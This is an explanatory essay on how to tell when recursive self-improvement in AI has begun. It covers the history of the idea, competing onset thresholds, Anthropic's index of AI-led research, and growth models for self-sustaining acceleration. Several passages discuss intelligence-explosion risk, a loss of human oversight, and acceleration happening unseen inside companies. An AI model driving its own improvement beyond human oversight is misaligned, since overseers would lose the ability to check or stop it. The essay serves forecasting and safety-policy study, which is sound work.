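# How to tell when recursive self-improvement in AI has started

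## What recursive self-improvement is and why its start is hard to date

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which in turn is better at building AI. "Self" is used loosely, for either one system that rewrites itself or a model that helps its makers train the next model. "Recursive" is used more strictly. In the survey *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) says the system must get "better at getting better" as well as better with time. If each round of improvement makes the next one larger or quicker, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities.

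Several leading AI companies now expect recursive self-improvement within a few years, and some people at these companies already see the first signs. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as the start, which people have defined differently for as long as the idea has existed.

### From von Neumann to seed AI

The oldest version of the idea, about machines that build machines, comes from a lecture the mathematician John von Neumann gave in Illinois in December 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He asked how today's plants and animals could descend from far simpler ancestors, when one would expect a machine to produce only things simpler than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and an automaton that builds another must contain a full description of it, plus rules for building it. Von Neumann proposed that machines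 below some minimum number of parts, which he guessed to be in the millions, make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines more complex than themselves. Above that threshold, the process "can become explosive". He added that all this would stay vague until somebody defined complexity properly. He had no unit for measuring his threshold, and anyone who tries to date the start of RSI still has much the same problem.

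The statistician I. J. Good applied the idea to intelligence rather than complexity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected it to design its successors, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes this argument at length. Good thought that such a machine would probably arrive before 2000.

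Good's argument depends on only one of the abilities in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, the ability to design machines. A machine that was superb at this but mediocre at law, poetry and chemistry would set off the same chain of improvements. Dating the start of recursive self-improvement to the arrival of Good's ultraintelligent machine therefore puts it later than his argument requires.

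Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, asked for much less. In a September 1966 article, excerpted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he wrote that to improve itself, a program would need a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognize an improvement when it found one. The programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, which put them on the wrong side of von Neumann's line. Minsky expected a rapid evolution to begin once programs had a "genuine capacity for self-improvement". In a sentence that Yampolskiy quotes, Minsky called this point a threshold and said it was hard to say how close it was.

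Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, coined the term "seed AI" in the 1990s. In the mailing-list post *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the coinage and stood by a definition of seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Another member of the list had asked what "understand" would mean for a program. The name suggests that a seed AI need not outperform its programmers at first, as long as it can grow. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Yudkowsky's later writings required the AI to become better at improving itself, beyond performing better at some task.

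### How AI gets better, and where AI already helps

Seed AI was supposed to edit its own program. The abilities of a present-day model sit mostly in billions of numbers, called weights, which training sets automatically, and companies make large advances by training a new model. That takes several ingredients:

- Training compute: the arithmetic operations that go into training, and so in practice chips, electricity and money.
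- Algorithms: the design of the model and the recipe for training it.
- Data: text and code, but also practice tasks on which a computer can grade the model's attempts.
- Experiments: smaller training runs that show whether an idea works before anyone stakes a large run on it. These use up compute too.
- Researchers' labour: deciding what to try, writing the code, working out what a strange result means.

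AI now does part of the work on most of these. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities. It divides the labour roughly into engineers' tasks, such as writing code for an experiment and fixing bugs, and scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas deserve compute. At that time AI helped mostly with the engineering. It also helped with data. One employee of a leading company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Companies had language models filter training data and grade answers on a huge scale, work that once needed human judgement. A successful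 researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Such anecdotes are hard to combine into an overall estimate, though, and the report also cites a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down.

The division of labour between people and AI has since shifted. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic report that in engineering, people at the company still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In research, they say, the company's model Claude can match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

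AI development contains a loop. A company finishes a model and gives it to its own staff, often before the public sees it. They use it to write code, produce data and run experiments for the next model. The next model can do some tasks that the last one could not, so the staff hand those over as well. Two large inputs, chips and human decisions about what direction to take, still come from outside the loop.

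Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Suppose a company uses four times as many operations to train this year's model as it used for last year's, and its new methods need only a third as many operations as the old ones to get the same result. Effective compute has then risen by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. "The same result" usually means the same training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. Toner and colleagues note that some companies have begun to track effective compute.

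The two factors matter differently for RSI. Yampolskiy points out that a system would have to design a faster kind of memory to improve itself recursively; buying more of the kind it already has would not count. In the example, the factor of 4 comes mostly from spending and the factor of 3 from research. But the 3 would be the same whether people or AI had found the new methods, so we cannot tell from effective compute alone whether AI is improving AI.

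### Four things that "it has started" can mean

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." In the same month, OpenAI wrote of "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). Anthropic had also spoken of early signs a few weeks before, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), meaning that AI was helping to speed up AI research. These statements could all be true even though they seem to conflict, because they are claims of different kinds.

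A small workshop that makes gears can show the difference. It buys a new cutting machine.

*Ability.* The machine can cut a gear as well as an apprentice can on the day it arrives, before it has cut one for a customer. OpenAI made a claim of this kind in September 2026, when it said that by its own metrics it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Fortune, 2026). One can test abilities in advance, but an able system may change very little because it is too expensive to run or too unreliable to leave alone.

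*Share of work.* A year later the machine cuts most of the workshop's gears. The equivalent claim for AI is that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, which Fortune (2026) reported in June. Coding is only one part of research, and the other parts may limit its speed, so this figure doesn't show that AI does 80% of the research. If coding took 40% of the time on a project and AI cut that to nothing, the project would still take 60% of the original time, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Toner and colleagues treat this as one of the main ways heavy automation could leave progress at a manageable speed. They call it the Amdahl's law model, after the rule in computing that the parts of a system that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole can run.

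*Rate.* The workshop now fills its orders in half the time. Clark made a rate claim about AI in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), predicting that progress "is going to speed up in coming years". A faster rate is what most people outside the companies would notice and care about. But it can have other causes. The workshop may have hired more staff, and an AI company may have bought more chips. Even a well-measured acceleration, like those companies and researchers reported in 2026, needs an explanation.

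*Dynamic.* The workshop uses the machine to build a better machine, which builds a better one again, and each helps more than the last. This is the claim closest to what von Neumann and Good had in mind. In September 2026, the newsletter Turing Post described the test as whether the gains make the next round of research more effective. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said that Codex, its line of coding models, was accelerating the research behind Codex's own improvement (quoted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, 2026, from the think tank FAI). That describes AI contributing to better AI, but one would have to compare that round of research with the next to know whether the process sustains itself.

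Self-improvement can easily stall. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs faster and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20%, the second by 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Zhang and colleagues find a similar pattern in experiments with language models that criticize and revise their own answers, where the gains level off after a few rounds. These set-ups are much narrower than a company with thousands of chips and new ideas coming in, so they are weak evidence about what would happen there. But they do show that a system can improve itself repeatedly without causing an explosion. Whether growth continues depends on how each gain compares with the rising difficulty of the next, a condition that economists can state exactly using growth models.

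The start of recursive self-improvement is hard to date because its most important feature, whether automation keeps accelerating progress, becomes visible last. Toner and colleagues describe an "explosion", in which automation multiplies research productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold and more, and a "fizzle", in which AI also takes over more and more of the research but capabilities level off early. The share of automated work rises in both, so it can't by itself show which is under way. The workshop's participants could not agree on which to expect, and the evidence then available did not help much because each camp could explain away the other's. For example, one side saw models' clumsiness with a mouse and keyboard as a lasting bottleneck, while the other saw it as a software gap that somebody would soon fill.

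### Who needs a line, and what a bad one costs

Forecasters need a definition of the start because a forecast has to be about a specific event. Axios reported that Clark gives a chance of more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The dates are close, but the events differ, because working with less human input is much easier than working with none. A forecaster who places the start too early can be proved right by an event that changes nothing, such as the spread of a better coding assistant. One who places it too late gives no warning, because by then everybody can already see what is happening.

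Some companies have safety policies that require stronger precautions once AI can do enough of their research, so where they draw the line determines when those precautions begin. OpenAI also wants international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A company that sets the line too low spends money on security and delays its work before it needs to, falls behind rivals that set theirs higher, and has a good excuse to loosen the rule. If it sets the line too high, the precautions arrive after the systems they were meant for, and may be harder to apply by then. Toner and colleagues expect that as AI takes over more of the research, it will produce fewer results that people can read and leave less time to check them.

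Lawmakers have the same problem with less information, because they know about automated research almost entirely from what companies choose to publish. A legal definition that covers any use of AI to improve AI would already include ordinary programming tools at many firms. One that requires visible effects outside the company could apply too late for a law to be useful. Toner and colleagues warn that a large acceleration could happen secretly inside a company, with little to see until the resulting systems began to operate outside it.

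Setting the threshold too late is worse than setting it too early, because by the time it is crossed there may be nothing anyone can do. A threshold set too early wastes money and patience, but it can be moved. This is a reason to prefer an early threshold, though not one so early that every software company has already crossed it, since that would give no signal.

Anyone who defines such a threshold must make five choices. The first is what must improve, such as the AI's skill at research or the overall pace of progress. The second is how much humans may contribute if the improvement is still to count as the AI's own. The third is whether the improvement must sustain itself or whether one cycle is enough. The fourth is how long it must last to count as a start rather than a temporary speedup. The fifth is which domains it must reach, since an AI could become superb at AI research and remain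 ordinary at medicine or engineering. Anthropic's definition requires AI to design and develop a successor system without people, which settles the first two choices and leaves the other three open.

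## Choosing what must improve and how little humans may do

An onset threshold is a stated condition that marks the start of recursive self-improvement. Whoever writes one has to decide which improvements count and how much of the work people can still be doing when they happen. AI can make AI better in many ways, most of them harmless. For example, a chatbot can correct a mistake in its own answer, and a program can find a cheaper way to train next year's model.

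### What has to get better

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on self-improving AI by what changes and by where the feedback comes from. The smallest change is to an output. In the Self-Refine method, a language model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it. The answer may get better, but the model starts its next task unchanged.

A change to the model's weights lasts longer. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter keeps the useful attempts, and the model trains on those. In a later method, Absolute Zero, the model also makes up the problems, and a computer checks the answers by running code. Other researchers leave the weights alone and change the harness, which is the software that gives the model its memory, its tools and its instructions for what to do and in what order. Liu and colleagues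 also count changes to the environment, such as the tasks an agent practises on.

All of these methods need something to propose changes, test them, choose among them and put them into effect. Liu and colleagues call it the improver, and write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)]

Here k is the number of the round, X is whatever changes, I is the improver and Φ is the feedback it uses. In ordinary self-improvement, X gets better each round while I stays the same, whereas in recursive self-improvement I gets better too. STaR is an example of the ordinary kind, since it uses the same recipe in every round.

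Rising scores can't show whether the improver is getting better or only the agent is. Suppose an agent's score on some test goes from 20 to 30 to 40. A fixed improver could produce that series, and so could one that was getting better while the remaining problems got harder. A direct test would give the improvers from round one and round five the same starting agent, feedback and computing budget. The improver has improved if the later version produces a larger gain, but not if the gains are equal.

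Yampolskiy drew a similar boundary in 2015 by classifying self-modifying software into three levels. At the lowest, software changes its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. At the second, weak self-improvement, a program tunes itself within a fixed design and soon runs into diminishing returns. Only the third, recursive improvement, could replace the original design with a completely different one, and do so more than once. Yampolskiy also distinguished two ways a system could find improvements. It could search through all possible programs up to some length, which is infeasible in practice, or it could have enough scientific competence to design and test its own replacement. AI companies are pursuing the second approach. Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive improvement, and Zhang and colleagues still judged in July 2026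 that no deployed system had convincingly reached it.

In a company, the boundary between the model and the improver is less clear. When a model writes and debugs the code that trains its successor, it is part of the improver, along with the staff and the chips. New weights therefore improve the improver if they make the model better at research, but not if they only make it better at an unrelated skill such as poetry. A threshold can require that AI has become better at AI research because of improvements that AI made earlier, without naming a particular component.

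A system can become more dangerous without meeting this requirement, which tests only for recursion. Gains from different sources multiply, so if better chips, better training and a better harness each double what a system can do, it becomes eight times as capable, even if nothing has become better at making improvements. A government worried about what AI can do would want a separate threshold for capability.

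### Self-reference as the threshold

Zhang and colleagues think the important line is instead whether an AI can work with a description of itself. Von Neumann held that a machine must contain a description of whatever it builds, and they argue by analogy that an AI may need a usable description of itself before it can keep improving on its own. It could then simulate its own operation to see what a change would do before making it, which they call introspection.

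The mathematics comes from the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any mechanical procedure f that turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. So one can write a program that obtains its own source code and computes with it, without anyone supplying the code. The best-known examples are quines, short programs that print their own text. Zhang and colleagues use the same technique to construct a program that runs its own code inside a simulated computer. They prove that their self-improving version is equivalent, in a particular sense, to the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help.

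Zhang and colleagues judge that today's language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor themselves to some degree, but nobody has shown that they have full access to their own workings or the authority to change them. The researchers call introspection only a candidate necessary condition for complete autonomy in their formal setting, and they note that their verdict on current models doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

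Self-description is not enough for self-improvement. A quine describes itself perfectly and never gets better. The hard part is recognizing a good change, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can always do so. Engineers don't need one in practice, because they can test one change at a time and accept some risk of being wrong. But detecting a small improvement can take many trials. Suppose a new version of a chess program wins 51% of its games against the old one, with no draws. Over 100 games, chance alone typically moves the score by about 5 percentage points, which hides the difference. It takes about 10,000 games to bring that down to half a point, and few experiments in AI research take as little time and computing power as a game of computer chess.

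I also doubt that introspection is necessary for the process companies are worried about. Suppose a model designs a better training recipe and its makers use that recipe to train the next model. The first model has to understand the recipe, the data and the results of earlier runs, but it doesn't have to simulate its own weights. Zhang and colleagues could reply that the whole training process is then being improved, and that the company's files give the model a description of that process. They do allow the description to be less than a full copy. But then a company could cross the threshold just by letting a model read those files, which would not be the deep change von Neumann had in mind.

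Their argument is more useful as a list of things to check, namely whether the AI can read and change its own training code, change its weights, and change the tests that decide whether a new version is better. Control of the tests may matter most, since Zhang and colleagues find that even the most sophisticated self-improving systems depend on outside benchmarks and human-designed criteria.

### Whose self is it?

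In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio doubts that recursive self-improvement has a clear "self," pointing out that a company's AI agents are many copies running on the same training. If they feed only on one another's work, Salvaggio expects something like the howl of a microphone held too close to its own speaker. Something outside has to supply variety and correction. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment."

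If most of a program's code changes from one generation to the next, it is unclear what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Yampolskiy gave a fairly simple answer to this objection to the word in 2015, when he suggested thinking of a system that builds a different system, one better at achieving the same goals. We can then find out whether one version of Claude made the next one better at research without settling whether the two are the same entity.

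The boundary of the system needs to be defined. If the system is the model alone, no current language model improves itself, because people, chips and grading software outside the model do much of the work. If it is the whole company, self-improvement is nothing new, since toolmakers have long used their own tools to make better ones. For an onset threshold, it makes most sense to include the AI models and the software they control, exclude people, and treat chips as a supply. The threshold can then limit how much may come from outside the system.

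Salvaggio's point about correction is harder to answer. AI companies now train models heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, especially in mathematics and coding. Salvaggio accepts that this has produced real abilities, but doesn't think they extend to everything research requires. He cites an experiment from summer 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the papers' authors graded the work. According to Salvaggio, the agents could do the engineering but failed badly at the rest, and they kept pursuing approaches that plainly weren't working.

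That is good evidence that people were still supplying something essential in mid-2026, but not that a loop will always need them, because outside correction doesn't have to come from a person. Human scientists also need experiments to correct them. Liu and colleagues list several sources of feedback, including people, the direct results of a task, other AI models acting as judges, and judging methods that change with experience. An AI can get its correction without a person if an experiment can show whether a new training method works, but it may still need a person if somebody has to decide which of a thousand working methods deserves more chips.

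### How much people may still do

Companies disagree more about the human role than about any other part of the definition. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others count only AI that works towards it fully autonomously.

On the loose reading, recursive self-improvement began long ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. This reading is useful because no obvious point separates a little help from a lot, and an early start date lets people follow the process as it grows. It can also include loops that later stall. Nobody can know at the beginning how far a loop will go, so if only those that led to an intelligence explosion counted, people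 could date the start only afterwards.

The loose reading is useful for describing a trend, but as a threshold it is already behind us.

Anthropic's definition, at the other end, requires an AI to develop its own successor fully autonomously. One advantage of this definition is that it marks the point where no step has to wait for a person, so human speed no longer limits the process. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that the process gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. A definition that allows no human involvement is also harder to stretch than one that allows a little.

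A threshold that requires full automation could be reached very late. The research group Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could "start" well before AI research is fully automated, depending on the definition, because AI would probably speed up the work a great deal before then. A company could also stay below the threshold indefinitely by having one employee approve each new model.

That last problem comes from treating two kinds of human involvement as one. People can contribute labour, such as ideas, code and corrections, and they can exercise oversight by watching the process and being able to stop it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." This wording allows for recursive self-improvement with oversight. An AI might do all the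 research while people keep the right to refuse the result, and progress could be almost as fast as it would be without oversight. I think an onset threshold should count only labour. Oversight matters enormously for safety, but losing it is a separate event from the start of recursive self-improvement.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an intermediate threshold he called the crossover, after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than the work of others. This fits the idea of self-improvement well, but "mainly" is hard to define. If a project needs both its researchers and its AI to succeed, each is responsible for the whole result, so there are no separate shares to compare.

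Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gets around this by asking what would happen if one side disappeared. She defines three milestones for any field of work:

- *Adequacy*: without humans, the machines can still make some progress, however slowly.
- *Parity*: removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans.
- *Supremacy*: removing the humans would speed progress up.

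Suppose a lab makes 100 units of progress a year, but would make 40 without its AI and 30 without its people. It has passed adequacy because the AI could make some progress alone. It hasn't reached parity, because losing the people would reduce its output by 70 units and losing the AI by only 60. These losses add up to more than 100 because people and AI make each other more productive. If the AI improved enough to make 50 units alone, while the people alone would still make 40, the lab would have reached parity. Supremacy would require the AI to make more than 100 on its own. Under Cotra's own definition, AI research is fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. This standard, whose 25% threshold she calls pretty arbitrary, falls between parity and supremacy.

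Even adequacy is a demanding standard. Cotra points out that tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce, but they would sit idle if every person stopped working. When she wrote, she doubted that AI research had reached adequacy. She thought that without people, even huge teams of AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks, though she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that the milestone had already passed. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. By those guesses, choosing a different milestone could move the start of recursive self-improvement by about three years.

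If the strict definition, seemingly the most demanding available, is about what AI *can* do alone, Cotra's milestones suggest it might be met before any great acceleration. An AI that could build a slightly better successor alone, over many years and at ruinous cost, would meet it. But that AI would be only barely adequate and far slower than a mixed team of people and AI, so nobody would hand their research over to it. This is why Cotra thinks we won't easily be able to tell when AI first reaches adequacy. If the definition is about what companies actually leave to AI, it would probably be met much later, once people hindered the work more than they helped.

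Of these lines, parity seems to me the best onset threshold. By then AI matters more to the pace of AI research than people do, which is roughly what Bostrom meant by crossover, but people still contribute enough to notice and react. Its weakness is that no company will stop all its researchers from working just to test for it. A company could approximate the test by splitting similar projects between AI without staff and staff without AI, then comparing the results. That would miss the work of choosing between projects, which may be where people matter most.

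### Anthropic's index of AI-led work

A company can more easily record who does what. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) offers a scale for this, modelled on a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. It divides an AI company's work into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large pieces under close direction and a person fits them together. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises it, redirects it and approves the output.

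Anthropic has adopted this approach for its own research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it wants to show the public how much of its research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and where its computing power goes. Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, Fortune reported the following month. The share was below 1% in February, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. By August, more than 90% of the measured work had reached the "collaborates" level or higher, but none had reached full autonomy.

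These figures put Anthropic far past the start on the loose reading, but on the strict reading it hasn't started, and the share at level 5, which is the number to watch, is still zero. The index is less useful for judging parity, because a person still corrects Claude's course when it leads a task, and the index doesn't show what would happen without those corrections. A few minutes of good advice might save a week of wasted experiments or make no difference.

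Part of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from the way the scale works. If many tasks were already near the top of level 3, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a lot of them into level 4. Claude could later improve a great deal within level 4 while the percentage hardly changes.

Who does the rating also matters. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as quite subjective, and a company rating itself has reasons to prefer a high number, which impresses investors, as well as a low one, which reassures regulators. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organizations and give them access to internal data comparable to what its own risk teams have. That would help with bias, but not with a deeper limitation that Epoch AI points out, which is that the list describes how people do AI research now. AI might make progress in completely different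 ways, or not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues. The index could then stall below 100% even though people had nothing left to contribute.

### Four cases

The definitions classify some real systems differently. The simplest case is automated tuning. Before a large training run, a program trains many small models with different settings, such as how far each training step moves the weights, and keeps the settings that work best. This produces a better large model but doesn't make the program any better at tuning.

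AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, comes closer to a loop. Its Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. Google DeepMind used it to speed up a calculation used in Gemini's own training, so Gemini helped to train Gemini. The calculation became 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

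The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a research system built to improve its own improver. It starts with a coding agent made up of a language model and a harness. The agent edits its own harness's code to produce a new agent, which tries to fix faults in real software. Agents that work go into an archive, and any of them can become the parent of the next. Over 80 rounds, the share of test problems that the best agent solved rose from 20% to 50%. A version in which the agent doing the editing never changed improved less, which is good evidence that the improver itself had got better. But the language model stayed the same throughout, and people chose the tests.

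The last case is a lab whose AI writes most of its code, such as Anthropic.

| Case | What gets better | Loose: AI helps improve AI | The improver gets better | Crossover: mostly AI-driven | Strict: no people needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tuning of training settings | Weights | Only if the tuner counts as AI | No | No | No |
| AlphaEvolve speeding up Gemini's training | Training code | Yes | Barely | No | No |
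| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness | Yes | Yes, at coding | Yes, within the experiment | Only if new code around the same model counts as a successor |
| Lab whose AI writes most of its code | Training code, harness and weights | Yes | Probably | Not shown | No |

The Darwin Gödel Machine meets more of these definitions than the lab does, yet it mattered much less to AI progress. It was a small experiment with a fixed model and a narrow goal, and it could have run for years without producing a better language model. The lab trains some of the most capable models in the world, with people involved at every important step. The experiment would meet a threshold based only on how the loop is structured, while the lab would not, so a usable threshold must also account for how much each round adds to the next.

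## Testing whether improvement sustains itself

The strictest threshold for the start of recursive self-improvement is that improvement sustains itself, meaning each gain in AI's research ability brings enough further progress to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next gain. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, but this would count only if the saving helped produce further savings, which in turn produced more.

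### The comparison with a chain reaction

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains self-sustaining improvement by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor, a layered pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which escape while others split more atoms. Whether the reaction can sustain itself depends on k, the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes.

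Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th layer and the 57th. On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, his team pulled out the last neutron-absorbing control rod in steps. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the final step it kept rising, doubling every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let the pile run. The value of k was then 1.0006, and if it had been 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off again.

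In AI research, as in the reactor, the yield of the loop matters more than how impressive any one step looks. The 57th layer was much like the 56th. A loop can also do a lot without sustaining itself. Below the critical point, each splitting started from outside leads to 1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k) splittings in all, which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and more than 1,600 when k is 0.9994.

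Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. Uranium atoms are all alike, so the same event can repeat indefinitely, whereas nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He therefore didn't expect a self-improving AI to follow a smooth, predictable curve, though he thought one might still estimate its average multiplication factor. Ideas also get harder to find, while atoms didn't get harder to split during Fermi's 28 minutes. A reader pointed out under Yudkowsky's post that Fermi had a theory good enough to predict the critical layer. AI researchers also have equations, but they have hardly any of the measurements needed to use them.

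### How one gain leads to the next

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts with a toy model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The papers make the software more efficient, so after two papers the same chips can run two researchers.

Researchers find the easy ideas first, so the next doubling takes more papers. Suppose it takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows down. Now suppose the work grows by only half each time, from two papers to three to four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and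 so on, so progress speeds up even though ideas are still getting harder to find.

The general version uses the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The derivation takes four steps:

1. To double efficiency, cumulative research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before it.
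3. Twice as many AI researchers are now available to do that work.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 in the version that slows down and 1.7 in the version that speeds up.

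Suppose software efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time and r is 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so the second takes 10.7 months and the third 9.5. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 12 / (1 − 0.891), or about 110 months. The formula gives infinite efficiency at that point, so some physical limit would have to slow progress before then. If r is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take a little over 6 years when r is 1.2 and almost 25 years when r is 0.8.

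Even in the self-sustaining version, software efficiency doubles only once in the first year and barely more than once in the second. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that AI algorithms have been tripling in efficiency every year, mostly through human research. So a process could meet the strictest definition of recursive self-improvement while moving more slowly than AI research did before anyone automated it. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but its speed also depends on how long the first doubling takes.

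The formula leaves out some practical limits on research. Ten researchers working for one month usually achieve less than one researcher working for ten months, because they duplicate effort and get in each other's way. Eth and Davidson note that allowing for this brings every path closer to steady exponential growth but doesn't move the tipping point. Training a new model also takes time, which limits how short a doubling can get.

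### While people still do part of the research

In the simple case, doubling the software's efficiency doubles total research effort. The increase is smaller while people still do much of the work. Suppose it is only 41%, which is half a doubling. With r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, so it takes 1.78 / 1.41, or about 1.26, times as long, and the process slows down. If s is the number of doublings of research effort that one doubling of efficiency brings, the condition for improvement to sustain itself becomes r × s > 1. At an r of 1.2, s has to exceed 0.83. With s at 0.5, as in this example, r has to exceed 2, compared with 1 in the simple case.

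Cunningham and colleagues give a way to estimate s from a company's accounts. If the company divides its research budget sensibly between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, s is roughly the share spent on running those systems. Almost no data exist on that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, but that part could have been tiny at the start.

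Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the condition as a reproduction number, much like the number of people one patient infects:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing were lost. The term χ, which Burtsev calls operational closure, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system. The term σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. When AI does all the research and nothing is lost, R is equivalent to r.

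Partial automation enters through χ, the share of the potential gain that is realized. This is different from how autonomous the AI is. χ can stay high if people check and adopt the AI's results quickly, and it will stay low if agents work alone but produce results that fail their tests. With a = 3 and σ = 2, R is 0.75 if half of the potential gain is realized and 1.2 if 80% is. A company could therefore cross the threshold by reorganizing its review process, without improving the AI. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress but doesn't change R.

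Burtsev also shows that several companies can cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. For example, two labs might each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 by learning from the other's papers, products and former employees. Together they would have an R of 1.1, but nobody would notice if every company tested only itself.

The model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* doesn't need a figure for how much of the research AI does. Cunningham and colleagues, who are nine economists, avoid the term recursive self-improvement because people use it so inconsistently. They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one thing when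 another rises by 1%:

(returns to research) × (research effort per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

The first of these is r. Partial automation affects the second. It is low while AI helps with only a few tasks, and it could fall again later if the tasks left to people delay everything else.

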